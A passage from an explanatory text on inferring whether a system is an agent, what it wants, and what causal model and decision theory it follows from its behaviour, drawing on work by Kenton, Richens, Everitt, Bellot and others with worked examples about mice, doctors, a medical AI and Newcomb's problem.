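The changes have to be large enough to change which choice is best. If the observer only lowers the chance of cheese on the right from 0.9 to 0.6, going right still succeeds 55 per cent of the time, and even a mouse that cares only about cheese won't change direction.

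### Variables for mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues model the mouse with three ordinary variables: its choice *D*, its position *X*, and whether it gets the cheese, *U*. They give each one a *mechanism variable*, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for *X* is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism for *U* is the probability of cheese on each side, and the mechanism for *D* is the mouse's decision rule.

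The difference matters most when the mouse plays many times. Secretly taking away the cheese once changes *U*, but the mouse has no chance to adapt. If the observer permanently moves the cheese to the other side, this changes the mechanism for *U*, and the mouse can learn to go the other way. The observer records the mouse's new decision rule after it has finished learning.

The observer then looks for direct causes in Woodward's sense, varying one variable at a time while holding the rest fixed. Even this tiny model has six variables, and so 30 ordered pairs to check, each under many settings of the other four. The observer finds that the mouse's decision rule depends on both the ice and the placement of the cheese, and that neither depends on the decision rule.

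### Telling ends from means

So far the observer knows that the mouse responds to the ice and to the cheese, but not which it cares about for its own sake. Two more tests settle this.

1. *Cut the link from the possible goal to whatever it affects.* To test position, the observer lets a coin toss decide whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ends up, and makes sure the mouse learns this. If the mouse still adjusts its choice when the ice changes, it cares where it stands. If it stops adjusting, position was only a means to cheese. Nothing in the model comes after the cheese, so there is no link to cut, and the mouse's response to the cheese passes this test.
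2. *Cut the link from the choice to whatever it affects.* The observer now makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, perhaps by carrying it to a random square. If the mouse was going right to get cheese, it should stop responding to where the cheese is. A mouse that turned towards cheese by reflex would go on turning, so its turning wouldn't count as a decision.

A dependence between mechanisms that passes both tests is called *terminal*. When one variable's mechanism has a terminal dependence on another's, the algorithm classifies the first variable as a decision and the second as a utility. Decisions and utilities linked in this way belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, *D* is a decision, *U* is a utility and *X* is neither. The observer had to choose the variables and say which were mechanisms, but did not have to identify the decision or the utility.

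Kenton and colleagues also apply this reasoning to systems that recommend content. Critics worry that such systems push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. One proposed remedy rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it gains nothing by changing them. But if the designers build that model from past users' clicks, a change in how people react to recommended content would change the model's predictions, and the system would learn to recommend different things. It would still be adapting to the way its recommendations change people, which the remedy was meant to prevent.

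### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm correctly identifies all the decisions, utilities and agents in a system that satisfies five assumptions. The most demanding assumption is that every agent responds optimally to every change in the mechanisms, which requires it to know about each change. A mouse that hasn't noticed the cheese has moved will keep going right, just as the worker chose without considering the job offer in her junk folder. When a system doesn't adapt, the observer can't tell from this alone whether it doesn't care, doesn't know, or can't work out what to do.

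The observer must also assume optimality to conclude that the mouse *wants* the cheese. Without that assumption, every row of the table would also fit Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed agent, here a mouse that hates cheese but chooses the actions that satisfy its preferences least.

Two of the other assumptions are mild. Agents must break ties the same way each time, so that their choices don't change without a reason, and the observer must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Another assumption is that only decisions have mechanisms with terminal dependences. The algorithm uses terminal dependences to find decisions, so this comes close to assuming that the definition is right.

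The remaining assumption concerns how agents are connected, and Kenton and colleagues give two cases where it fails. In one, a robot has the same utility as the person it helps, and the algorithm treats the two as a single agent. In the other, Ann's action affects only Bob's payoff, but Bob's action affects Ann's. Ann might still gain from a policy that Bob takes into account, such as rewarding people who help her. The algorithm misses this influence and classifies her choice as a chance event.

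### Thermostats and frozen policies

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines connecting a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known it would control an air conditioner, they would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

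They say the same about most policies produced by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the policy is frozen once training stops. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

This explains why thermostats heat cold rooms, but it is too permissive as a test for agency. If a plumber chose the rock to block the pipe, she would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together pass as an agent. So do a doorstop and whoever made it. These combinations pass because they include a person, and the goal the test reveals is that person's. Similarly, retraining a policy in many environments shows what the training process selects for, not what the existing policy would do in a new environment, which someone about to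 use it needs to know.

"Frozen" can also be misleading. A language model's weights don't change while someone is using it, but it can read about a new rule in its prompt and act accordingly. This could be adaptation to a changed mechanism or just a fixed response to a new observation. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that Kenton and colleagues never say what makes something a mechanism. For a mouse that always goes to the side where the cheese is, the algorithm finds an agent if the model includes mechanism variables, but not if it represents the same facts with ordinary variables alone. This objection seems more serious than the thermostat case, because the result changes although the system and its history stay the same.

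### Which variables?

The algorithm's result also depends on what else the model includes, as Kenton and colleagues accept. If the model leaves out the cheese, the algorithm will label the mouse's position as the mouse's utility. In another of their examples, a learning system has a *critic* that predicts how much reward each action will bring and an *actor* that uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed model contains two agents, one pursuing accurate predictions and the other pursuing actions with high predicted reward. A coarser model contains one agent that pursues reward.

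In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every attribution of agency depends on choices they call arbitrary. An observer has to decide where the system ends and its environment begins, which variables could be the source of its actions, what counts as really having a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

They are less arbitrary than that suggests. Once an observer decides to test the rock alone, with a wider pipe, the rock fails the test regardless of what the observer hoped. Some models are also better than others. A model without the cheese gives the wrong answer about the mouse's position, and adding the cheese corrects it. An observer can never be sure that a model includes everything that matters, but this is true of causal models in general.

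### Is "agent" the shorter description?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposed an earlier test that requires no interventions. It classifies a system as a device if the best description of it is a list of reactions to its inputs, and as an agent if the best description is a goal. A falling stone is a device, because a goal of reaching the ground would still leave its parabolic path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "turn on the heating when it is cold" and "keep the room at the right temperature" are about equally simple.

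They tested the idea on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four balloons. A device chooses its next move according to its last move and what is in the cell ahead. An agent heads for one of the balloons, with some mistakes. The test gives the two kinds of explanation equal probability at the start and updates by Bayes' rule:

- When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device.
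- When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent.
- When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was only 36 steps away, the odds in favour of an agent were nearly 100,000 to 1. The route was inefficient, but a list of reactions explained it even less well.
- When it headed for one balloon and then turned back to another, the result depended on the hypotheses. It was clearly an agent if agents could change their goals, and a device if they couldn't.

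The last result shows that whether a system looks like an agent depends heavily on the observer's list of possible goals. If that list had included going round in circles, the first triangle might have looked like an agent too.

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the test. When a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is so simple that no description could be much shorter than the behaviour itself. The test also considers only what the system actually does, so a lucky fit like the rock's could pass for agency. The first objection is right, but the second is weaker, at least for the rock, because "it stays where it is" is at least as short as "it wants to block the pipe".

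The two approaches differ most clearly on frozen policies. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network only reacts to the position on the board, but a full list of its reactions would be enormous, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. They therefore see a strong case for treating it as an agent. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the network without its training process is not an agent, because it would presumably keep playing for more territory even if someone changed the rules so that the player with less territory won.

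### Scores for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a score that measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. To allow for imperfect agents, they consider every level of success the system could have, and for each level they predict its choices with the most random policy that achieves it.

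Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best of these policies also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so the score is

$$0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2-\ln0.5\approx0.19.$$

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always went the other way would get the same score, because the score measures only how predictable the choices are. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect.

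The score doesn't distinguish ends from means. On the icy floor, a mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 for wanting cheese and 0.69 for wanting to be in the right-hand square. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that if a choice affects a goal only through certain other variables, the system's score for those variables is at least as high as its score for the goal. The trivial utility function is a problem here too, because any system without randomness gets the maximum score for "wanting" to do exactly what it does.

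The score can also be higher for a narrower goal than for the true one. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid, making it easier to reach. An optimal agent's score for the true goal fell, because reaching the target was now weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score stayed higher when they searched for the best-fitting goal, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target and so appeared to pursue only that part.

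Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like the following that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a grid contains no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese can do no better than one wandering at random. If the grid does contain cheese, the mouse may want that piece or any piece, to eat it now or later, or just to stop being hungry. A second mouse makes goals even harder to infer, because a mouse that walks away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or may be trying to mislead the other.

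Experiments can answer several of these questions. We can put cheese in the empty grid, swap cheddar for brie, or feed the mouse beforehand. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that some more finely specified goal will always fit the same results. But the difference between two such goals matters in practice only if they would lead to different behaviour in some situation, and then the observer knows what to test next.

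### Not trying, or not able?

A mouse that misses the cheese may not want it, or may be bad at finding it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by measuring how fully a language model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given:

$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{result of acting at random}}{\text{result of using its abilities fully}-\text{result of acting at random}}.$$

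In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is noisy. The experimenters first test how accurately it estimates a block's height when that is its only task. They then simulate the towers it would build with estimates that accurate. Two random blocks have an average combined height of 15 centimetres. If the simulated towers average 17.2 centimetres and the real ones 16.1, the model scores (16.1 − 15) / (17.2 − 15) = 0.5.

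Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most fell short of a full score, often because they took too few measurements, and prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the scores are out of date. A low score may also reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of effort, because a model that measures well as a separate task but badly while building a tower may be worse at doing several things at once. And because the experimenters supply the goal, a low score doesn't reveal what else, if anything, the model is pursuing.

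### A key without a door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran an experiment much like Kenton and colleagues' first test. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to cross a grid to a goal square. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to collect a key first. It succeeded every time. They then removed the door but left the key. A model that valued the key only for opening the door should have ignored it.

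The model usually left the key alone, but it picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games. If so, the key is not quite a means or an end for the model, and an algorithm that must classify it as one or the other will misdescribe the model.

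The researchers also looked inside the model to see whether its mistakes came from false beliefs. They trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the language model's internal activity, and it identified about 70 per cent of the cells correctly. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Those moves may have been sensible given the model's beliefs, as Sam's spoonful of wasabi was given hers. Some of the matches are probably coincidences, though, since often more than one of the four possible moves is good.

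Reading goals from a network's internal activity is at an even earlier stage. Xu and Rivera (2024) call their work in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* "quite preliminary". According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to recognise networks that had learned from sparse rewards, which they treated as a sign of goal-directedness. Such a classifier could detect an effect of sparse rewards other than goal-directedness.

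Researchers may be able to reconstruct a map from a model's internal activity even if the model doesn't use that map to decide where to go. By Woodward's standard, the map is a cause of the model's moves only if changing the map would change the moves. Arghal and colleagues tried a version of this test by replacing some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where they had moved the goal or the agent. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the parts of the text that described the grid or came just before the move. Replacing it in a single layer, at the positions they had used to reconstruct the map, had no effect.

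## How well does observed behaviour predict choices in a changed environment?

An observer who can't look inside an agent can still try to infer its beliefs about the world from its choices, then use those beliefs to predict what it will do when the world changes. For example, a language model that moves the wrong way on a grid may have false beliefs about where things are. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems about such inferences. If an agent copes well with enough different changes to its environment, its choices determine a nearly complete causal model of that environment. But if an observer has watched the agent in only one environment, even a simple change can make its next choice impossible to predict.

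### What a doctor's switching points reveal

Suppose a doctor chooses between an antibiotic, which cures bacterial infections, and an antiviral, which cures viral ones. She can't tell which kind a patient has. An observer knows that a cure is worth 1 to her and a failure 0, and wants to learn her credence *p* that a patient's infection would be bacterial if the patient had had a flu vaccine.

Watching her treat vaccinated patients shows only whether *p* is above or below one half. To measure it, the observer sets up a lottery, at least in imagination. With probability *q*, someone vaccinates the patient in advance and leaves the infection to chance. Otherwise, someone makes sure that the infection is viral. The doctor knows *q* but not the result of the lottery. The antibiotic then works with probability *qp* and the antiviral with probability 1 − *qp*, so she is indifferent when *qp* = 1/2.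 If she switches to the antibiotic as *q* rises past 0.625, then *p* = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. (If *p* were below one half, she would never switch, and the observer would use a lottery with a certain bacterial infection instead.)

The observer repeats this for patients prevented from having the vaccine. If she now switches at 0.833, her credence in a bacterial infection is 0.6, so she thinks the vaccine affects which infection people get. Finally, the observer leaves vaccination alone. If she switches at 0.769, her credence is 0.65, and she must think a quarter of patients have had the vaccine, because 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.65.

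Richens and Everitt (2024) generalise this technique in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. The method starts with the variables that directly affect the agent's utility and works back to their causes, using one switching point for each unknown probability.

### What the theorem says

An agent's *regret* is the expected utility it loses by not following the best policy. A *local intervention* changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing its value, adding 2 to it, or swapping yes and no. Suppose an agent's regret is at most δ after every local intervention and every lottery over such interventions, including those that hide some of the agent's information. Richens and Everitt prove that the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. The model is exact if δ is zero, and for small δ the error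 in each of its probabilities grows in proportion to δ.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The observer knows the agent's utility function.
- The agent's decision doesn't change the parts of the environment that affect its utility. The doctor's prescription, for example, doesn't change which infection the patient already has.
- The best decision depends on what the environment is like.
- The variables include all common causes of other variables, although the agent needn't observe them.

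The result also holds only for "almost all" environments, which excludes exact coincidences. For example, suppose a variable affects how widely some quantity varies but not its average, and the agent's expected utility depends only on the average. The agent then has no reason to respond to that variable, so its choices can't reveal the effect.

The recovered model includes hidden causes, as well as variables that matter to the agent only as evidence. If the doctor used a patient's temperature to guess the infection, the model would include the causes of fever, even if she didn't care about fever itself.

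Regret makes the probabilities inferred from switching points less precise. If the doctor's regret is at most 0.05, each inferred probability can be off by at most 5 per cent of its value. The probability of a bacterial infection is then between 0.76 and 0.84 with the vaccine and between 0.57 and 0.63 without it, so the observer knows that the vaccine has an effect. If her regret can be as high as 0.2, the ranges are 0.64 to 0.96 and 0.48 to 0.72. These overlap, so the observer can't be sure the vaccine has any effect. With imperfect agents, the method therefore finds strong causal links but may miss weak ones.

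These are probabilities in the world as well as in the doctor's mind, because the theorem assumes that she actually does nearly as well as possible. A doctor with false beliefs would still reveal them by where she switched, but she would have more regret.

The observer can then predict choices that nobody has tested. Suppose vaccination rises from 25 to 90 per cent, and curing a viral infection becomes three times as valuable as curing a bacterial one. The doctor should now use the antibiotic only if the probability of a bacterial infection is above 0.75. That probability was 0.65 at the old vaccination rate, so she would have chosen the antiviral, but it is 0.78 at the new rate, so she will choose the antibiotic if she still does what is best. Richens and Everitt prove in general that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any goal that depends on the variables in the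 model.

### What it leaves open

Richens and Everitt describe their result as showing that robust agents must have learned a causal model. Levine more carefully notes that the theorem doesn't show how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. An enormous table listing the best treatment for every lottery would also satisfy the theorem. The table would contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model, even if no part of the table resembled one.

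The observer also has to know the utility function. Suppose the doctor cares half as much about curing viral infections as bacterial ones. She would then switch at 0.625 if her credence in a bacterial infection were 0.53, but an observer who thought she valued all cures equally would infer a credence of 0.8. The same behaviour can fit very different combinations of credences and utilities, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed for goals and planning with their reversed agents.

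The condition that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most agents that act over many steps. Levine reports a later theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel that covers some of them. If an agent can pursue a large enough family of multi-step goals, we can infer from its policy how likely each action is to change the environment in a given way. Even if the agent usually fails, the error in each inferred probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for goals of *n* steps, so making the goals four times as long halves the error.

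Both methods require a lot from the observer. The switching-point method requires knowing the agent's exact policy for as many lotteries as the observer chooses. Levine says it is an open problem how many experiments would be needed if each one showed only a single choice.

### Watching only one environment

Usually the observer has watched an agent in one environment and wants to know what it will do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much can be predicted in that case. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to an inner causal model. Halpern and Piermont's axioms give one reason to describe an agent this way, even if the agent doesn't compute its choices that way.

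An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its inner model gives the correct probabilities for what follows each of its decisions there. In symbols,

$$\hat P_d(V)=P_d(V)\quad\text{for every decision } d,$$

where *V* stands for all the variables, *P* for the real probabilities and *P̂* for those in the agent's model. A competent agent with enough experience might satisfy this. But grounding doesn't require the agent to be right about what would happen if someone changed one of the other variables.

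Many inner models can fit the observed data. An agent is *weakly predictable* after a change if at least one decision isn't best in any of these models, so the observer can rule it out. It is *strongly predictable* if the same decision is best in all of them. With only two decisions, the two conditions are equivalent.

Suppose the change fixes a variable *Z* at the value *z*, the agent observes some context *c*, and utility lies between 0 and 1. For each decision *d*, let *a* be the share of past cases with both *c* and *z*, let *e* be the average utility in those cases, and let *m* be the share of cases in which *Z* had another value. The agent is weakly predictable if and only if there are two decisions *d* and *d*\* such that

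$$\frac{a_d\,e_d}{a_d+m_d}-\frac{a_{d^*}\,e_{d^*}+m_{d^*}}{a_{d^*}+m_{d^*}}>0.$$

The left-hand fraction is the lowest expected utility that *d* could have in any inner model that fits the data, and the right-hand fraction is the highest that *d*\* could have. If the lower bound for *d* exceeds the upper bound for *d*\*, the agent won't choose *d*\*. The bounds differ so much because nobody has observed the result of a decision for the *m* cases after *Z* changes, so the lower bound counts them all as failures and the upper bound counts them all as successes. When the inequality fails for every pair, Bellot and colleagues construct inner models that fit the data equally well but differ in which decision is better.

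### The medical AI

In the main example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure also affects recovery and has two levels, 0 and 1. The AI is grounded, so it knows how often patients at each level recover on each treatment. The hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to level 1. Which treatment will the AI choose?

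There are five equally common types of patient, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart. Two inner models agree on everything in the first three columns of this table but disagree about the second drug:

| Type | Blood pressure now | Which treatments work now | With pressure set to 1, model A | With pressure set to 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 only | 1 only | 1 only |
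| 2 | 0 | 1 only | Neither | 0 only |
| 3 | 0 | 0 only | 1 only | 0 only |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | 1 only | 0 only |
| **Recovery rate on 0, on 1** | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

In the present environment, the AI chooses treatment 1 under either model, and no amount of data from that environment can show which model it has. With the second drug, an AI with model A expects recovery rates of 0.8 on treatment 1 and 0.2 on treatment 0, so it still chooses treatment 1. An AI with model B expects 0.4 on treatment 1 and 0.8 on treatment 0, so it switches to treatment 0.

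The theorem gives the full range of possibilities. Bellot and colleagues define an agent's *preference gap* as the difference between the expected utilities it assigns to two decisions. Here there is no context to consider, so both denominators equal 1. Types 1 and 4, who make up 0.4 of all patients, already have blood pressure at level 1, and the drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 works for both types and treatment 0 only for type 4. The other 0.6 of patients could respond in any way.

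1. *Treatment 1 over treatment 0.* At worst, treatment 1 works only for types 1 and 4, a rate of 0.4. At best, treatment 0 works for type 4 and for everyone whose blood pressure changes, a rate of 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The smallest possible gap is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which is the gap in model B.
2. *Treatment 0 over treatment 1.* At worst, treatment 0 works only for type 4, a rate of 0.2. At best, treatment 1 works for everyone. The smallest possible gap is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Model A's gap is −0.6, so some models favour treatment 1 even more strongly.

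Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The data still help, because without them either gap could have been as low as −1.

The AI would be easier to predict if more patients already had blood pressure at level 1. Suppose a share *s* of patients did, and that treatment 1 still cured all of them and treatment 0 half. The smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 would be *s* − (*s*/2 + 1 − *s*) = 1.5*s* − 1, which is positive when *s* is more than two-thirds. But if half the patients or fewer were at level 1, no recovery rates would make the AI predictable. An observer can therefore best predict an agent's response to a change when the change makes everyone resemble cases that were already common.

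### Other kinds of change, and other assumptions

The medical AI knew exactly what the second drug would do to blood pressure, but an agent may know only that something about a variable has changed, and not what. Bellot and colleagues prove that each preference gap could then be anywhere from −1 to 1, however the agent behaved in the old environment.

Some information about the new environment helps. Suppose the hospital moves the AI to an older population, in which 90 per cent of patients have blood pressure at level 1, and the AI knows this figure but not the reason for it. For patients at level 1, the gap in favour of treatment 1 is then at least −0.56, while the calculated minimum for treatment 0 is −1, which rules nothing out. These limits are cautious, so the AI may be more predictable than they suggest.

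Data from further environments can only tighten the limits. Suppose a change fixes both blood pressure and weight, and 70 per cent of patients already have the right blood pressure, 70 per cent have the right weight, and 49 per cent have both. Since fewer than half already match on both, the observer can't predict the AI's choice. But suppose the AI and the observer have also seen a trial that fixed everyone's weight. In that trial, 70 per cent of patients already have the right blood pressure. If treatment 1 cures all of these patients and treatment 0 cures half of them, the smallest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is 1.5 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.05, so the AI will choose treatment 1.

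Causal knowledge can help even more. If nothing hidden affected both blood pressure and recovery, patients moved to level 1 would respond like those already there. An AI that knew this would expect treatment 1 to cure everyone and treatment 0 to cure half, so its choice would be certain. The five types violate this assumption, because a patient's type affects both blood pressure and recovery.

The limits are looser if the AI is less than ideal. If its probabilities can differ from the real ones by a total of 0.1 for each treatment, the two minimum gaps fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.6 and −0.9. Bellot and colleagues estimate these lower values by random sampling and get −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI, like Dziewulski's shopper, notices only differences in utility above some threshold, the observer can't rule anything out unless a gap exceeds that threshold.

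The AI may also have learned a slightly different goal, such as its own idea of health instead of the test result that doctors record. Suppose the AI agrees with the test in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the test shows recovery. The minimum gaps are then −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, both minimums fall to −1 and prediction is impossible.

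### Does the AI think it is being fair?

A decision can be best on average and still harm some people or treat them unfairly. Bellot and colleagues ask whether an observer can tell how unfair or harmful the AI itself expects its decisions to be. Their definition of fairness compares what happens to a person with what would have happened if that person had belonged to a different group. Suppose 70 per cent of women recover on a treatment. The AI might think that none of the treated women would have recovered if they had been men, or that all of them would have. It could therefore believe that being men would have changed their recovery rate by anything from −0.7 to 0.3.

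This range always includes zero, so behaviour in one environment can never show that the AI thinks it is being unfair. The range always has a width of 1, so behaviour can't show that the AI thinks it is being even roughly fair either. An experiment that randomly assigned people to groups could narrow the range, but nobody can randomly assign sex or race. The observer can rule out some values under a different definition of fairness, which compares average outcomes for two groups while holding everything else fixed.

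The results for harm are less bleak than the paper's introduction suggests. Under the paper's definition, a treatment harms someone who would have done better on the alternative. In the medical example, before the second drug is introduced, treatment 1 cures everyone at level 1, so it can't harm them. At level 0, each treatment cures a third of the patients. Choosing treatment 1 harms nobody if the two treatments cure the same third, but if they cure different people, it harms a third of the patients at level 0, or 20 per cent of all patients. The observer can't tell which of these the AI believes, but can be sure that it doesn't expect to harm more than 20 per cent of patients.

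### Why the theorems don't conflict

Richens and Everitt's observer sees how the agent responds to a huge range of interventions, while Bellot and colleagues' observer sees none of these responses. If the hospital had tried the second drug on a few patients and told the AI it had done so, the hospital would have seen directly whether the AI switched to treatment 0. The observers also start with different knowledge of the agent's goal. The doctor's observer knows which drug cures which infection, and so knows her utility for every combination of drug and infection. The medical AI's observer knows that the AI wants patients to recover, but not how the AI thinks recovery depends on treatment and blood pressure.

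The positive theorem also assumes a much more successful agent than the negative one does. An agent with nearly no regret after every intervention must already have the right answer for each of them, whereas a grounded agent needs to be right only about the effects of its own decisions in one environment. Models A and B can't both be right about the second drug, so at least one of them would lead to high regret in the new environment. An observer who knew that the AI would do well there, and knew what the second drug does, could predict its choice by working out which treatment is better. Kenton and colleagues make the same sort of assumption when they test for agency by seeing whether a system adapts.

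An observer worried about a particular change should therefore test that change, or one close to it, instead of collecting more data from the original environment. When a test would be too dangerous, the observer could ask a language model how it would act. Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis because a model's actions might not match its answers.

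## Can choices show which decision theory an agent follows?

The medical AI's observer assumed that the AI would choose the treatment with the higher expected utility. Calculating expected utility requires the probability of each outcome *if* the agent acts in a certain way, and philosophers disagree about what this "if" means. The disagreement makes no difference in most everyday choices, so an observer who wants to know which meaning an agent uses has to look for unusual problems where different meanings lead to different choices.

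### Three ways to suppose an act

In *evidential decision theory*, the agent supposes she has learned that she will do *A* and updates her other beliefs to match. In *causal decision theory*, she supposes that an intervention makes her do *A*, so her beliefs about anything the act doesn't affect stay the same. The first is like seeing the worker take job *c*, and the second is like accepting the job on her behalf.

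Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a third option. They treat an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function, which takes in her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. In *functional decision theory*, she supposes that the output of this function is *A*, and changes everything that depends on the output, including the behaviour of anything else that computes the same function. If *f* is the function and *x* is what she has observed, the three expected utilities of *A* are

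$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Evidential:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_o P(o\mid A)\,u(o)\\
\text{Causal:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_o P(o\mid do(A))\,u(o)\\
\text{Functional:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_o P(o\mid do(f(x)=A))\,u(o)
\end{aligned}$$

where *o* ranges over the possible outcomes.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the functional agent's supposition to a case with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If the sum had been different, both displays would have been different, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors are only correlated, because one would still be pink if the other had been green.

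### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which the theories disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes an agent who sees $1,000 in a transparent box next to an opaque box. She can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted she would take both.

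Suppose she cares only about money and thinks the predictor is right with probability *q*, whichever choice she makes. If she is an evidential agent, one box is worth 1,000,000*q* to her, and both boxes are worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *q*). She takes one box when

$$1{,}000{,}000\,q>1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000\,(1-q),\quad\text{that is, when } q>0.5005.$$

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, an evidential agent values taking only the opaque box at $990,000 and taking both boxes at $11,000, so she takes one. A causal agent reasons that her choice can't change what is in the opaque box. If her credence that it is full is *r*, she values taking only that box at $1,000,000*r* and taking both at $1,000,000*r* + $1,000, so she always takes both. A functional agent takes one box if the predictor works by modelling her decision function, since a different output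 would have led to a different prediction.

The threshold is so low because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out that the predictor needn't be much better than chance when the stakes are high enough. They suggest that employers who guess whether their staff are trustworthy create problems of this kind.

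An observer can learn more by changing the amount in the transparent box. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, an evidential agent leaves the transparent box if it holds less than $980,000, while a causal agent takes it even if it holds only a dollar.

Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one, though these are opinions about a hypothetical choice.

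### Common causes

To distinguish evidential from functional agents, we need a correlation that doesn't come from anyone predicting or copying the agent. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a parasite makes people fond of cats and also has unpleasant effects. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Suppose she values petting it at 1 and being infected at −100. Thirty per cent of people who pet kittens have the parasite, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't.

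An evidential agent values petting the kitten at 1 − 30 = −29 and leaving it alone at −10, so she leaves it alone. A causal agent pets it because petting doesn't cause infection. A functional agent also pets it, because her infection didn't involve any computation of her decision.

So taking one box and refusing to pet the kitten points to evidential decision theory, taking both boxes and petting the kitten points to causal decision theory, and taking one box and petting the kitten points to functional decision theory. An agent who takes both boxes and refuses to pet the kitten fits none of the three.

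However, an evidential agent might also pet the kitten. If the parasite works by making people want to pet cats, she can notice how strongly she wants to. Suppose half of the people with such a strong urge are infected, whether or not they act on it. Once she has noticed the urge, petting gives her no further evidence of infection, so she compares 1 − 50 for petting with −50 for not petting. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, and Ellery Eells gave a well-known version of it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it works in an older form of the case, where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. They add that if everyone were an evidential agent, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation. They recommend that philosophers abandon the example. *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) also argues that common-cause cases can't separate the theories. It compares them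 to a game in which the predictor interferes with the agent to make the prediction come true.

The tickle defence doesn't help in a case from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). An AI system that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the system perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. She asks it for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and it will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. Her message explains all this.

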